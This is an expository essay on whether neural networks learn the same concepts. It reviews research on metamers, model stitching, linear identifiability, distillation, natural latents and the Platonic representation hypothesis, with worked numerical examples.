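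The disagreement is partly about terminology. Geirhos and colleagues counted a picture of many small bottles as a bottle texture, even though each bottle has a shape. Some of what they called texture is what Burgert and colleagues call local shape. Whichever term is used, the older CNNs depend more than people do on small patterns and less on how those patterns fit together.

This balance also varies with what the pictures show. Burgert and colleagues trained networks with the same ResNet-50 architecture on medical and aerial images. Those trained on medical images relied more on colour, and those trained on aerial images more on texture, perhaps because fields and housing estates have characteristic patterns but no standard outline.

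### Metamers

In both kinds of experiment, the researchers decided in advance which cues to test. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, used a method that needs no such list. Metamers are inputs that differ physically but produce the same response in some system. To make one for a network, the researchers took the following steps:

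1. Show the network a photograph and record its activity A at a chosen layer.
2. Show it random noise and record the activity A′ at the same layer.
3. Leave the network's weights alone and adjust the noise, pixel by pixel, to reduce ‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖, the difference between the two activities relative to the size of the first. Repeat this for 24,000 steps.
4. Keep the result only if the two activities match far better than those for random pairs of photographs, and the network puts both pictures in the same category.

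The result need not look like the photograph. Suppose a picture has two pixels and the layer has one unit, which adds them. The photograph is (3, 5), so the unit's activity is 8. If the noise starts at (6, 0), the activity is 6, and the procedure raises both pixels equally until they reach (7, 1). The activity now matches the photograph's, but the difference between the pixels is still 6, because the unit doesn't respond to it. In a real network, anything the chosen layer doesn't respond to can also stay as it was in the noise.

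If the activity matches at one layer, it also matches at every later layer and in the final answer, so the network must recognize the metamer about as well as the photograph. To test whether people could recognize metamers too, Feather and colleagues showed them metamers of 400 photographs and asked them to choose among 16 categories, so guessing would be right 6.25% of the time.

Metamers from early layers usually looked like the original photographs. People recognized fewer metamers from each later part of the network, and they did little better than chance on those from the last layers, many of which looked like noise. All ten standard vision networks in the experiment showed this decline, including five trained on larger datasets. Networks trained without category labels gave similar results, and so did networks trained to recognize spoken words.

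Feather and colleagues tested whether these pictures contain some feature of cats that all networks can detect and people can't by showing each network's metamers to the others. The other networks generally failed to recognize metamers from the late layers of a standard ResNet-50. Across all the networks and layers, the metamers that people could recognize were largely the ones that other networks could recognize. Many of a network's invariances, which are changes in the input that leave its response the same, therefore seem to be peculiar to that network. Feather and colleagues call these idiosyncratic invariances.

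This incompatibility is stronger than the failure of a linear map. Suppose a layer of network A has the same activity for a photograph of a cat and for its metamer, but network B recognizes only the photograph. Then no map of any kind from A's activity at that layer can reproduce B's answers, just as no map could turn the colour learner's representations into the shape learner's. Real activities match only approximately, so a map that magnified minute differences could still reproduce B's answers, but it would hardly be simple.

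Ordinary test accuracy can't reveal such a conflict. Test photographs differ in pose, lighting and background, which networks learn to ignore because the labels don't depend on them. But the training and test sets don't include metamers, such as noise that produces the same activity inside a network as a photograph of a cat, so a network's response to them doesn't affect its training or its score. Two networks could classify every test photograph correctly and still put each other's metamers in different categories.

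However, the metamers don't show that each network has a coherent but incompatible concept of a cat. Unlike in the grammar experiments, researchers have no description of either network's category that predicts how it will classify new noise images.

Several changes made the metamers more or less recognizable:

| Change | Effect on people's recognition of the metamers |
|---|---|
| Training on repainted ImageNet | no detectable improvement |
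| Adversarial training | clear improvement |
| Training with random changes of the same size | no comparable improvement |
| Filtering AlexNet's inner signals before reducing their resolution | large improvement in the middle layers, little in the last |
| Favouring smooth pictures when making the metamers | some improvement, but less than from adversarial training |

The first row shows that texture bias doesn't explain the result. In adversarial training, researchers repeatedly search for a small change to a picture that pushes the network towards a wrong answer, then train the network to give the right answer despite the change. Both people and other networks recognized the metamers of adversarially trained networks more easily, so this training seems to remove some of the private invariances. Resistance to such changes can't be the full reason, because the more resistant of these networks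 did not have significantly more recognizable metamers. People still found metamers from the late layers of every network harder to recognize than photographs.

People may have private invariances too. Researchers can record everything in a network and adjust a picture until it matches, but they can't do this with a person's visual system. *MAME* does describe a way to explore metamers using people's feedback. Feather and colleagues doubt that every recognition system has such large private invariances, because changes in training and architecture reduced them in networks.

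### Joining two networks

Model stitching experiments seem to be evidence against incompatibility. In 2015, Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi joined the early layers of one image network to the later layers of another through a simple added layer, and trained only that layer. The early layers were largely interchangeable. In 2021, Yamini Bansal, Preetum Nakkiran and Boaz Barak joined networks that had the same architecture but different random seeds or training methods, often with little loss of accuracy. They could even join a network trained with category labels to one trained without them.

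Such results support the view that networks learn much the same thing. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) includes common representations among the universal phenomena that such a theory could explain. The evidence from large pretrained models needs to be considered separately.

Stitching can succeed where Li and colleagues' linear maps did poorly because the task is easier. Their maps had to predict every unit in the second network, with all units counted equally, while a joining layer only has to pass on the information the second network needs to classify a picture. If two networks sort pictures into the same categories but arrange the pictures within each category differently, as Mehrer and colleagues found, the joined network can classify well even though many internal details of one network have no counterpart in the other.

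A successful join shows that the front network has kept enough information to classify the pictures, and that a simple layer can translate it into a form the back network can use. But a join can succeed even when the two networks use different information, as Smith and colleagues found with their colour and digit networks. A failed join is also hard to interpret, because the right translation might be non-linear or the joining layer's training might have gone wrong.

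Stitching also can't detect private invariances if researchers test only on photographs. Suppose we join the early layers of network A to the later layers of network B, then test the joined network on a cat metamer generated from A at the layer where they meet. A's activity at that layer is almost the same as for the original photograph, so the joined network should classify both images as cats. The complete network B, given the same metamer, may not recognize a cat in it. The joined network has A's invariances, and its high accuracy on photographs doesn't show whether B shares them.

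The metamer and stitching results are therefore compatible. We could test them together with the method that Athanasiadis and colleagues proposed, because it fits the joining layer on artificial inputs that are metamers of the front network. If private invariances are as common as Feather and colleagues' results suggest, two standard ImageNet networks should look less similar under this method than under ordinary stitching, and the drop in similarity should be smaller for two adversarially trained networks.

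## When equal predictions force matching concepts

For many types of network, two networks that assign exactly the same probability to each label on every input must also have matching concepts, at least in the last layer and up to a change of coordinates. Agreement on test photographs is a weaker condition, since two image classifiers can agree about nearly all of them and still disagree about a metamer.

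These networks turn an input x into a list of numbers f(x), which is the representation in the last layer. They also have a list g(y) of the same length for each label y. The probability of a label is

p(y | x) ∝ exp(f(x) · g(y)).

The dot product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, which gives each label a score. The network takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, so the probabilities add up to 1. Most image classifiers and most language models work this way. In a language model, the labels are the possible next words or pieces of words.

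Here are two such networks, with two numbers in each list, looking at the same picture.

| | Network 1 | Network 2 | Score in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The picture, f(x) | (2, 1) | (3, 1) | |
| "Cat", g(y) | (1, 0) | (1, −1) | 2 |
| "Dog", g(y) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| "Truck", g(y) | (−1, −1) | (−1, 0) | −3 |

Both networks therefore give probabilities of 72.7% for a cat, 26.8% for a dog and 0.5% for a truck. To get the second network from the first, multiply f by the matrix A with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), and multiply each g by the inverse transpose of A, which has rows (1, 0) and (−1, 1). The two changes cancel for any invertible matrix, as they did in Braun and colleagues' two-layer networks:

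(Af) · (A⁻ᵀg) = fᵀAᵀA⁻ᵀg = f · g.

### Solving for the representation

So a linear change of coordinates never affects the predictions. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that, conversely, if two networks of this kind give exactly equal predictions and the labels are varied enough, their representations differ only by a linear map. Such representations are called linearly identifiable.

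The proof is short. Dividing the probability of one label by that of another cancels the total, and taking the logarithm leaves

log [p(a | x) / p(b | x)] = (g(a) − g(b)) · f(x).

In the example, this number is 5 for cat against truck and 4 for dog against truck. If we write (s, t) for the unknown f(x), Network 1's label lists give the equations

2s + t = 5 and s + 2t = 4,

whose only solution is (2, 1). Network 2's lists give 2s − t = 5 and s + t = 4, whose only solution is (3, 1). The right-hand sides are the same because the probabilities are. In general, if the representation has M numbers, we pick M pairs of labels and make their differences the columns of a matrix L for each network. Then

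L₁ᵀf₁(x) = L₂ᵀf₂(x), so f₁(x) = (L₁ᵀ)⁻¹L₂ᵀf₂(x).

The matrix in front of f₂(x) doesn't depend on x, so a single linear map translates the representation of every input.

The proof needs L₁ and L₂ to be invertible, which Roeder and colleagues call the diversity condition, and this requires at least M + 1 labels. If "cat" and "dog" were the only labels in the example, we would have one equation, s − t = 1, which (2, 1) and (7, 6) both satisfy. A network could then encode anything, such as the size of the animal, in the direction that doesn't affect its predictions. GPT-2 chooses among about 50,000 words and pieces of words, far more than the count of numbers in its last layer, so it can meet the condition. A standard ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet can't, because it has 1,000 labels and 2,048 numbers in its last layer.

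Equal predictions here means equal probabilities, which is a much stronger condition than equal answers. The Clock and Pizza networks give the same sums, but a Pizza network gives its answer a lower probability when the two numbers are far apart, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. The theorem also guarantees the translation only on inputs where the predictions agree, so the translation can fail on other inputs, as it did for the shape and colour learners.

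However, the two networks can have completely different architectures below the last layer. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) extends the result approximately to earlier layers. There, the representations match, up to rigid transformations such as rotations, and how closely they match depends on how much the later layers stretch or shrink the differences between inputs.

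Even an exact linear map can mix all the units together, so the theorem doesn't imply that a unit in one network has a counterpart in another. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) reports that in four networks trained on ImageNet, the more selectively a unit responded to one kind of thing, the more likely it was to have a counterpart in another network. The pattern was weaker in three language models.

Roeder and colleagues also measured how closely an invertible linear map connects the representations of two trained networks. They used canonical correlation analysis, which looks for weighted sums of one network's units that correlate as strongly as possible with weighted sums of the other's. The average correlation is 1 if the map is exact. In networks that learned to match the top and bottom halves of small photographs, the average rose during training and was higher with more data or more units.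 Among four sizes of GPT-2, the last layers were more alike than the three earlier layers the researchers tested, as the theorem would suggest.

### Predictions that nearly match

No two separately trained networks give exactly equal probabilities, so the practical question is what happens when the probabilities are close. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages

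Σ p(y | x) · log [p(y | x) / p′(y | x)]

over the inputs, with the sum running over the labels. It is zero only if the two networks' predictions are equal. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved that the KL divergence can be as small as we like while the representations stay far from any linear relation.

For example, two networks could each place four labels at the points of a compass. In the first, "cat" is north, "dog" east, "truck" south and "ship" west. In the second, "dog" and "truck" are swapped. The label vectors all have length ρ. Each picture's representation has length 1 and points within a few degrees of its label's vector, and the angle between the two is the same in both networks.

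For a picture of a cat whose representation points 10° east of north, the first network's second most probable label is "dog" and the other's is "truck". If ρ is 3, that label gets a probability of about 8%, and the KL divergence for this picture is about 0.26. If ρ is 18, the label gets less than one part in two million, and the divergence is about 0.00001. The representations are the same for both values of ρ. No linear map connects the two networks' representations, because cats and trucks point in nearly opposite directions in the first network and at right angles in the second, and a linear map sends opposite directions to opposite directions.

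Nielsen and colleagues simulated their own version, increasing ρ from 3 to 18. The KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average canonical correlation never rose above 0.001.

One of these networks treats a cat as more like a dog, and the other treats it as more like a truck. But this difference affects only probabilities that are almost zero, and ordinary training penalizes errors in them very little. Nielsen and colleagues also show that if every training input has a single label, two networks can both come arbitrarily close to a perfect loss and still have dissimilar representations.

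The researchers looked for the same effect in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Each network had only two numbers in its last layer, so they could plot the categories as clusters. Trucks lay between cars and ships in one training run and between cars and horses in another. The two networks had nearly equal test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, and an average canonical correlation of 0.55.

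This resembles the swapped labels, but it isn't an example of the theorem because the two networks made very different predictions. The KL divergence between them was about 1.1, even though they performed equally well. Restricting the last layer to two numbers probably increased the mismatch, since a cluster in a plane has room for only a few neighbours.

Nielsen and colleagues then looked for a distance between predictions that does control the representations. Theirs compares logarithms of probabilities, so that unlikely labels count. For the cat picture with ρ = 18, the two networks' log-probabilities for "dog" differ by about 21, although both probabilities are minute. The main term in the distance is the largest value, over the labels, of

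√Var[log p(y | x)/ψ − log p′(y | x)/ψ′],

where the variance is taken over the inputs. The scaling factors ψ and ψ′ measure how much each network's log-probability for the label varies relative to a reference label. If the whole distance is at most ε, then the dissimilarity of the representations, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 2Mε.

With two numbers in the representation, the guarantee is empty unless ε is below 0.25. For the CIFAR-10 pair, the distance was about 1.55.

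Nielsen and colleagues trained networks from 20 random seeds at each of five widths, from 16 to 256 units per layer, on an artificial task with points in a plane. As width increased, the distance between networks shrank and varied less, and their representations became more similar. The theorem about KL divergence shows what is possible for some pair of networks, but these results suggest that the inductive biases of large networks may help them avoid the worst cases.

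### Students that lose their teacher's concepts

Networks that make close predictions can still have dissimilar representations. This matters in distillation, where engineers train a student network to imitate a teacher's predictions. The standard method reduces the KL divergence between the two networks' predictions. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) compares it with a method that directly matches their logits, the scores that are converted into predicted probabilities. The average squared difference between two networks' logits does limit how dissimilar their representations can be.

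A small KL divergence gives a guarantee too if no probability falls below some τ, but it is a weak one:

(logit distance)² ≤ (4(ln τ)²/τ) · KL.

For τ = 0.001, the factor multiplying the KL divergence is about 190,000, so a divergence of 0.0001 still allows a squared logit distance of about 19. With GPT-2's 50,000 labels, τ could be at most 0.00002.

On an artificial task, all the students were 99.9% accurate, but their average canonical correlation with their teachers was 0.58 when trained on KL divergence and 0.999 when trained on logits. The researchers also used artificial pictures of birds from 33 classes, each with an attribute such as crest colour. They trained the teachers on both the classes and the attributes, and a linear probe could read the attributes from the teachers' representations. In students trained on KL divergence, the probe did only slightly better than guessing, although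 these students classified the birds most accurately. In students trained on logits, it recovered much more information about the attributes, though still less than in the teachers. The scores for unlikely classes presumably carried this information.

The KL students have less of the concept than their teachers, since probes could read it in the teachers but can barely read it in the students. Teacher and student don't conflict over which birds have red crests, but someone who had found a concept in the teacher couldn't count on finding it in a student that made nearly the same predictions.

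### The same final lessons in a different order

Networks with the same starting weights can also end up with different representations because of what they learned earlier. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained pairs of small convolutional networks on handwritten digits. One network in each pair learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, while the other learned the two groups in reverse order. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same examples in the same order.

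A network that moves to a new task tends to forget the old one, so comparing the networks before this shared phase would have been uninformative. The shared phase lets both recover. Mutlu counted a pair as matched once both networks were at least 97% accurate and their accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Of 20 pairs, 16 met this criterion within 10,000 training steps.

Mutlu compared representations using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how closely two networks match in which inputs they represent as similar. The difference score was 1 minus the average CKA at two inner layers, so identical representations would score 0. The matched pairs averaged 0.139, and the two networks in a pair gave different answers for about 3.1% of the test digits. Five pairs whose training continued to 50,000 steps averaged 0.190, so there was no sign that the difference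 shrank with further training.

Disagreement on 2.74% of the digits is high for networks this accurate. After 10,000 steps, the two groups had error rates of about 1.4% and 1.5%, so a network from one group and a network from the other would disagree on about 2.9% of the digits if they never made the same mistake. The two histories seem to have led to largely different mistakes.

It is less clear that the two histories left different concepts. CKA ignores rotations but registers other linear changes of coordinates, so part of the 0.139 could come from those changes rather than from different concepts. Mutlu also trained new linear classifiers on the frozen representations. With 500 examples per digit, classifiers for the two histories differed by only 0.09 percentage points on average. With 50 examples per digit, the gap was 0.58 points, so both networks contained the information, but it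 was slightly easier to use in one.

The effect does not depend on learning different digits at different times. In a further experiment, the two models in each of five pairs learned upright digits and digits turned by 90° in opposite orders, with all ten digits in both stages. The models in every pair matched in accuracy, and the average difference score was 0.162.

This small-scale evidence comes from one author, one compact architecture and one easy dataset, and several of the experiments used only five pairs. It also lacks a baseline of pairs that learned the tasks in the same order but with the examples shuffled differently. Without that, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from task order and how much from the general tendency of training runs to diverge.

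### Variables that another agent must share

The theorem about last layers applies only to one mathematical form of network, which doesn't describe people or many other learners. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider the more general case of two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about what they observe but explain it with different hidden variables, or latents. They ask when Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever variable he uses.

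Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of what they observe. Wentworth and Lorell define two properties that a hidden variable can have:

- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent once we know the variable, so it accounts for everything that either part reveals about the other.
- Redundancy: we can work out the variable from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

A variable with both properties is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas in a sealed container is approximately a natural latent. We can measure it in any reasonably large region of the gas, and once we know it, learning the positions and speeds of the molecules in one region gives us almost no information about those in a distant region.

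Their basic theorem is that any mediating variable determines any redundant one. If X₁ and X₂ each reveal some fact, that fact is part of the information they share, so a variable that accounts for everything they share must determine it.

The theorem also holds approximately, as an example with coin tosses shows. Someone tosses a coin 2,000 times, and all biases from 0 to 1 are equally likely beforehand. X₁ is the first 1,000 tosses and X₂ is the rest. Bob's variable is the coin's bias, which mediates perfectly because someone who knows the bias learns nothing about X₂ from X₁. Alice's variable is whether heads or tails came up more often in X₁.

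Her variable is nearly redundant, because the same side usually wins both batches. The winners are likely to differ only if the bias is within about 0.03 of a half, which has a prior probability of about 6%. On average, someone who has seen only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about who won the first, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows Bob's bias has at most twice that uncertainty about Alice's winner, or about 0.12 bits.

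The translation goes only one way, since knowing that heads won doesn't tell us whether the bias is 0.6 or 0.9. Alice's variable isn't a mediator either. If heads won the first batch by 900 to 100, we would expect a similar result in the second, which we couldn't predict from knowing only that heads won.

Suppose that Alice's variable mediates. Wentworth and Lorell prove that it is guaranteed to be a function of any mediating variable Bob might use if and only if it is a natural latent. The basic theorem covers the "if". The "only if" holds because Bob could use X₁ itself as his variable. Once X₁ is known, it gives no further information about X₂, so it counts as a mediator. He could use X₂ for the same reason. Alice's variable must therefore be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the definition of redundancy.

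If both agents use natural latents for the same two parts, each agent's latent determines the other's. The map between them need not be linear, so the match is weaker than the one Roeder and colleagues found. The map may also be hard to compute. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that two agents would still have to work out which of their words refer to which natural latents.

A natural latent may not exist. An exact one requires a quantity that can be computed from either X₁ or X₂, always with the same result, and X₁ and X₂ must be independent given its value. Many pairs of observations share no such quantity except trivial constants. For a weight on a frictionless spring, the value of the Hamiltonian meets at least the first condition across time, because energy stays constant. The value of the Lagrangian does not, because it changes as the weight moves.

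The guarantee also requires that Bob's variable account for everything that connects the two parts, and that Bob agree with Alice about how to divide the world into parts. Nobody has shown that the inner layers of a trained network generally meet the first requirement.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The theorem applies only if a natural latent exists. John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is the empirical claim that the world contains many suitable abstractions, and that a wide variety of minds will come to use them. An abstraction here is a short summary that keeps the information relevant to predicting other things, as temperature does for a gas.

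Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn new words from a few examples, which would be hard if they didn't already have most of the relevant categories. Wentworth and Lorell also cite human concepts that researchers have found inside neural networks, and the Platonic representation hypothesis that large models are converging on one representation.

The hypothesis matters to people who want to control advanced AI, because instructions and goals are made of concepts. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth argues that if the hypothesis failed badly, an AI that wanted to keep humans around would protect whatever fit its own category of "human". That might include substitutes that needed fewer resources and that we wouldn't recognize as people. The AI also couldn't follow instructions faithfully if they had no reasonably short translation into its own concepts. If the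 hypothesis is broadly true, most human concepts have such a translation, and researchers can at least try to find it. Wentworth gives a 10–20% chance to the pessimistic view, which he attributes to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI.

Yudkowsky disagrees about which concepts will match. He wouldn't be surprised to find a recognizable concept of electrons in an AI, because electrons are part of the environment it has to predict. He expects larger differences in concepts about action, and the largest in concepts that depend on the thinker's own workings, which he thinks include human values. Another example is "easy to understand", since an AI might have nothing that corresponds to effort. Another commenter answers that an AI which predicts human behaviour well would need to represent human values anyway, though this gives it no reason to adopt them.

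*Abstractions are not Natural* makes the more general objection that minds share abstractions mainly because the minds themselves are similar. If two systems are identical except that one has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white one, only the first will form a concept of blue. Different goals can also lead to different concepts. Suppose a player can turn each pixel on a 6-by-6 board black or white. One player scores points for making the top half black and the bottom half white, and another for making a white rim around a black 4-by-4 square. If both have to use short programs, the first will probably develop concepts of "top half" and "bottom half", and the second of "rim" and "middle". A player with unlimited memory might need none of these concepts, because it could store the right action for each pixel.

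A defender of the hypothesis could exclude each of these cases by requiring similar senses, environments, constraints and goals. But that would reduce the hypothesis to little more than the claim that similar minds think in similar ways.

The main reply in the discussion rejects most of these exclusions. It accepts that the systems need mostly the same environment, but it argues that different senses only slow convergence, since humans can't see infrared or radio waves but found both concepts useful as their abilities grew. Different goals shouldn't matter among systems with broad abilities, and if such systems failed to converge, that would be strong evidence against the hypothesis. Weaker or more specialized systems may each use only part of a shared set of natural abstractions. A system can also do without these abstractions by computing everything in fine detail, but this takes an enormous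 amount of computation.

In the pixel game, the board starts in a random state, so no part of it helps predict any other, and there is nothing for a natural latent to capture. "Top half" and "middle" come entirely from the players' goals, as the objection claims. But suppose an observer sees finished boards without knowing which player made them. Either the left or the right half is enough to identify the player. The player determines the whole board, so once the player is known, neither half adds information about the other. The player's identity is therefore an exact natural latent. Any observer that predicts the boards correctly, and whose hidden variable accounts for the connection between the two halves, must be able to tell the players apart, whatever its own goals are.

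This supports the defenders where the environment has that kind of structure, but the definition does not help with the colour camera, because the theorem assumes that both agents observe the same things. The reply also makes the hypothesis harder to test. Most of the networks in the earlier experiments learned one narrow task, so a defender could say that they used different parts of the common stock, or that some of them were wrong. Large pretrained models are a fairer test because they must predict many kinds of text or pictures.

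## Whether large pretrained models converge on one representation

Pretrained models learn from huge, varied collections of text or pictures before anyone adapts them to a particular job. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose that such models are becoming more alike inside. According to their hypothesis, networks trained with different objectives, on different data and even on different kinds of data, are converging on one statistical model of reality in their representations. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on the wall of a cave. Photographs and sentences are the shadows, and the models gradually recover the world that casts them. (The natural abstraction hypothesis is a similar claim about minds in general.)

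Huh and colleagues prove a version of this for an idealized world. The world is a series of events, and each kind of data records every event in its own way without losing anything. A learner sees pairs of observations and has to tell those that occurred close together from those paired at random. For a learner that does this as well as possible, the dot product of the representations of a and b is

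f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))] + c,

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together and c is a constant. Suppose that rain occurs in 10% of moments, umbrellas in 5%, and both together in 4%. Unrelated events with these frequencies would coincide in only 0.5% of moments, so the ratio is 8 and its logarithm is about 2.1. The ratio is the same whether the learner sees pictures of rain and umbrellas or reads the words. Both learners therefore end up with the same dot products, and their representations can differ only by a rotation or reflection.

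Real data lose information. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that a picture can't easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", and a description of a solar eclipse leaves out much of what it is like to watch one. They expect two models' representations to match only to the extent that their data contain the same information. In a preliminary test, language models represented a picture more like vision models did when given longer descriptions of it.

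### Three reasons to expect convergence

In real models, Huh and colleagues suggest three causes of convergence. One is the number of tasks a model must learn. A network that learns only the word "blick" can ignore either shape or colour, but if it must also learn words for red things, squares and large things, it has to encode colour, shape and size, and so does any other network with the same vocabulary. Predicting the next word of ordinary text amounts to doing many tasks at once.

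Another cause of convergence is capacity. If some representation is best for a given objective, two small networks may both be unable to express it and learn different approximations, while two large ones can both learn it. But a large network can also fit the same data in more ways, which could lead large networks to different representations. Huh and colleagues answer that networks are biased toward simple fits, and that this bias is stronger in larger networks.

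The grammar experiments fit the last two causes poorly, since the larger networks there differed more sharply from one another. But those networks were trained on one narrow task, and the hypothesis concerns models trained on many. The argument from many tasks covers only which features a network encodes, so two networks that both encode shape and colour can still assign different meanings to "blick".

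### The original evidence

To compare two models, Huh and colleagues give both the same n items and find, for each item i, the k other items that each model represents as most similar to it. If N_A(i) and N_B(i) are these two sets of neighbours, the mutual nearest-neighbour overlap is

(1/nk) Σ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)|,

with the sum running over all the items. It is 1 if the models always choose the same neighbours, and about k/(n − 1) if they have nothing to do with each other.

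The first comparison covered 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places, with k = 10. Models that did well on more of 19 other visual tasks were more like one another, while the weak models differed in various ways. However, 56 of the 78 were trained on assorted collections of realistic or artificial pictures. The strong models may resemble one another partly because they all learned from ordinary photographs.

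The more surprising result came from comparing vision models with language models. Each item was now a picture from Wikipedia with its caption. The researchers gave the picture to the vision model and the caption to the language model, then compared the neighbours of 1,024 such items in the two models. For each pair of models, they tried all combinations of layers and kept the highest score. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models. Language models with a better match also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

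The highest overlap was about 0.16, meaning that the two models shared an average of 1.6 of an item's ten neighbours, compared with 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment with major differences left to explain. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that the trend continues in newer language models if the captions are clean and informative, but that a vision model and a language model still match far less well than two models of the same kind.

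In a smaller study, Huh and colleagues measured how far apart each of two language models placed 20 colour words. Separately, they counted how often colours occur within four pixels of each other in small photographs. Both methods arranged the colours roughly as people perceive them.

### Neighbours that agree and distances that don't

The usual alternative to neighbour overlap is CKA (centered kernel alignment), the measure that Mutlu used on the digit networks. It takes every pair of items into account. Let K be the table of dot products between one model's representations of the items, and L the same table for the other model. Centre both tables, which has the same effect as first subtracting each model's average representation from all of its representations. Then

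CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² · Σ L_ij²),

where each sum runs over all pairs i and j. CKA is 1 if the tables are proportional, and it doesn't change if one model's representation is rotated or uniformly enlarged.

The two measures can disagree completely. Suppose two models each represent five pictures with a single number.

| | Cat | Dog | Car | Truck | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −4 | −3 | −1 | 0 | 8 |
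| Model B | 6 | 5 | −5 | −4 | −2 |
| Nearest neighbour in both | dog | cat | truck | car | truck |

With k = 1, the neighbour overlap is 1, the highest possible, but the two models arrange the items differently. Model A puts the ship far from everything else, so the truck is closer to the cat than to the ship. Model B puts the animals far from the vehicles, and the truck is five times closer to the ship than to the cat.

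Each row averages zero, so the tables are already centred, and with one number per item the formula reduces to

CKA = (Σ aᵢbᵢ)² / (Σ aᵢ² · Σ bᵢ²) = (−50)² / (90 · 106) ≈ 0.26.

This is hardly better than nothing. If we shuffled Model B's five numbers among the pictures at random, the average CKA would be 0.25.

Huh and colleagues first tried CKA and found only a very weak trend, even among models of the same kind. They argue that CKA is too strict, because it may not matter exactly how dissimilar two unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates. That is a fair reason to compare nearest neighbours instead for some purposes. But their idealized learners agree on all the distances, and evidence from neighbours can only support a narrower claim.

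### Correcting for width and depth

A CKA of 0.25 from shuffled numbers suggests that models can also look alike by chance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that this chance similarity grows with model size. When each representation contains many numbers relative to the number of test items, CKA is well above zero even between unrelated representations. Neighbour overlap is mostly unaffected, because its chance level depends only on the number of neighbours compared (k) and the number of test items (n). Depth also raises chance similarity when a study reports the highest score across all pairs of layers. A language model with 32 layers and a vision model with 24 have 768 such pairs, and the highest of 768 chance scores is likely to be higher than the highest of 100.

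Their correction uses the models' own representations:

1. Compute the score as usual, including the search for the best pair of layers.
2. Shuffle which caption goes with which picture, using the same shuffle in every layer, and repeat the whole computation. Do this many times.
3. Find the threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed.
4. Report (s − τ) / (1 − τ), where s is the original score, or zero if s is below τ.

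If CKA rises from 0.30 for a small language model to 0.40 for a large one while τ rises from 0.20 to 0.35, the corrected score falls from 0.125 to 0.077.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models on the same Wikipedia items. The table gives the correlation between each measure and the language models' ability.

| Measure | Before correction | After correction |
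|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance (the mismatch left after the best rotation) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

A version of CKA restricted to short distances showed no alignment after correction. So the models' representations increasingly match in which items are neighbours, but apparently not in how far apart those neighbours are. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on shared local neighbourhoods. Video models showed the same pattern.

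Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) offer an explanation in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*. In their account, each item has a few attributes from a large common set, and a model represents the item by adding the directions that stand for those attributes. Models share the attributes but weight them differently and add different errors. Items with many attributes in common will be close together in any good model, but the exact distances depend on how the model weights the attributes.

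They also doubt that the effect of width is purely accidental. A wider representation has room for attribute directions that interfere less with one another, which could make wide models actually more alike. In 30 models, they found that the estimated attribute directions interfered less when the representation was wider.

### Whether the global trend really vanished

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, object to the way the correction treats the search for the best layers. If the items are shuffled at random, the average CKA between two layers is

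√(PR_A · PR_B) / (n − 1),

where PR, the participation ratio, measures how many directions a layer effectively uses. (In the five-picture example both ratios are 1, which gives the 0.25.) Some layers use many more directions than others, so their accidental scores are higher. When the researchers keep the highest shuffled score over all layers, the threshold tends to follow whichever pair of layers has the highest accidental score. That pair need not be the one where the models really match best. If its accidental score grows quickly as models get larger, the correction can erase a real trend.

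Shi and colleagues checked four families of language models. The table gives the average rank correlation between a model's size and its CKA with the vision models, using the best pair of layers.

| Language models | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend disappeared or reversed in the three families where the highest accidental score grew at least as fast as CKA. It survived in Pythia, where the highest accidental score grew more slowly than CKA. When they compared the middle layers or the last layers instead, the corrected trend kept its original direction in all four families. They conclude that convergence in overall geometry remains an open question.

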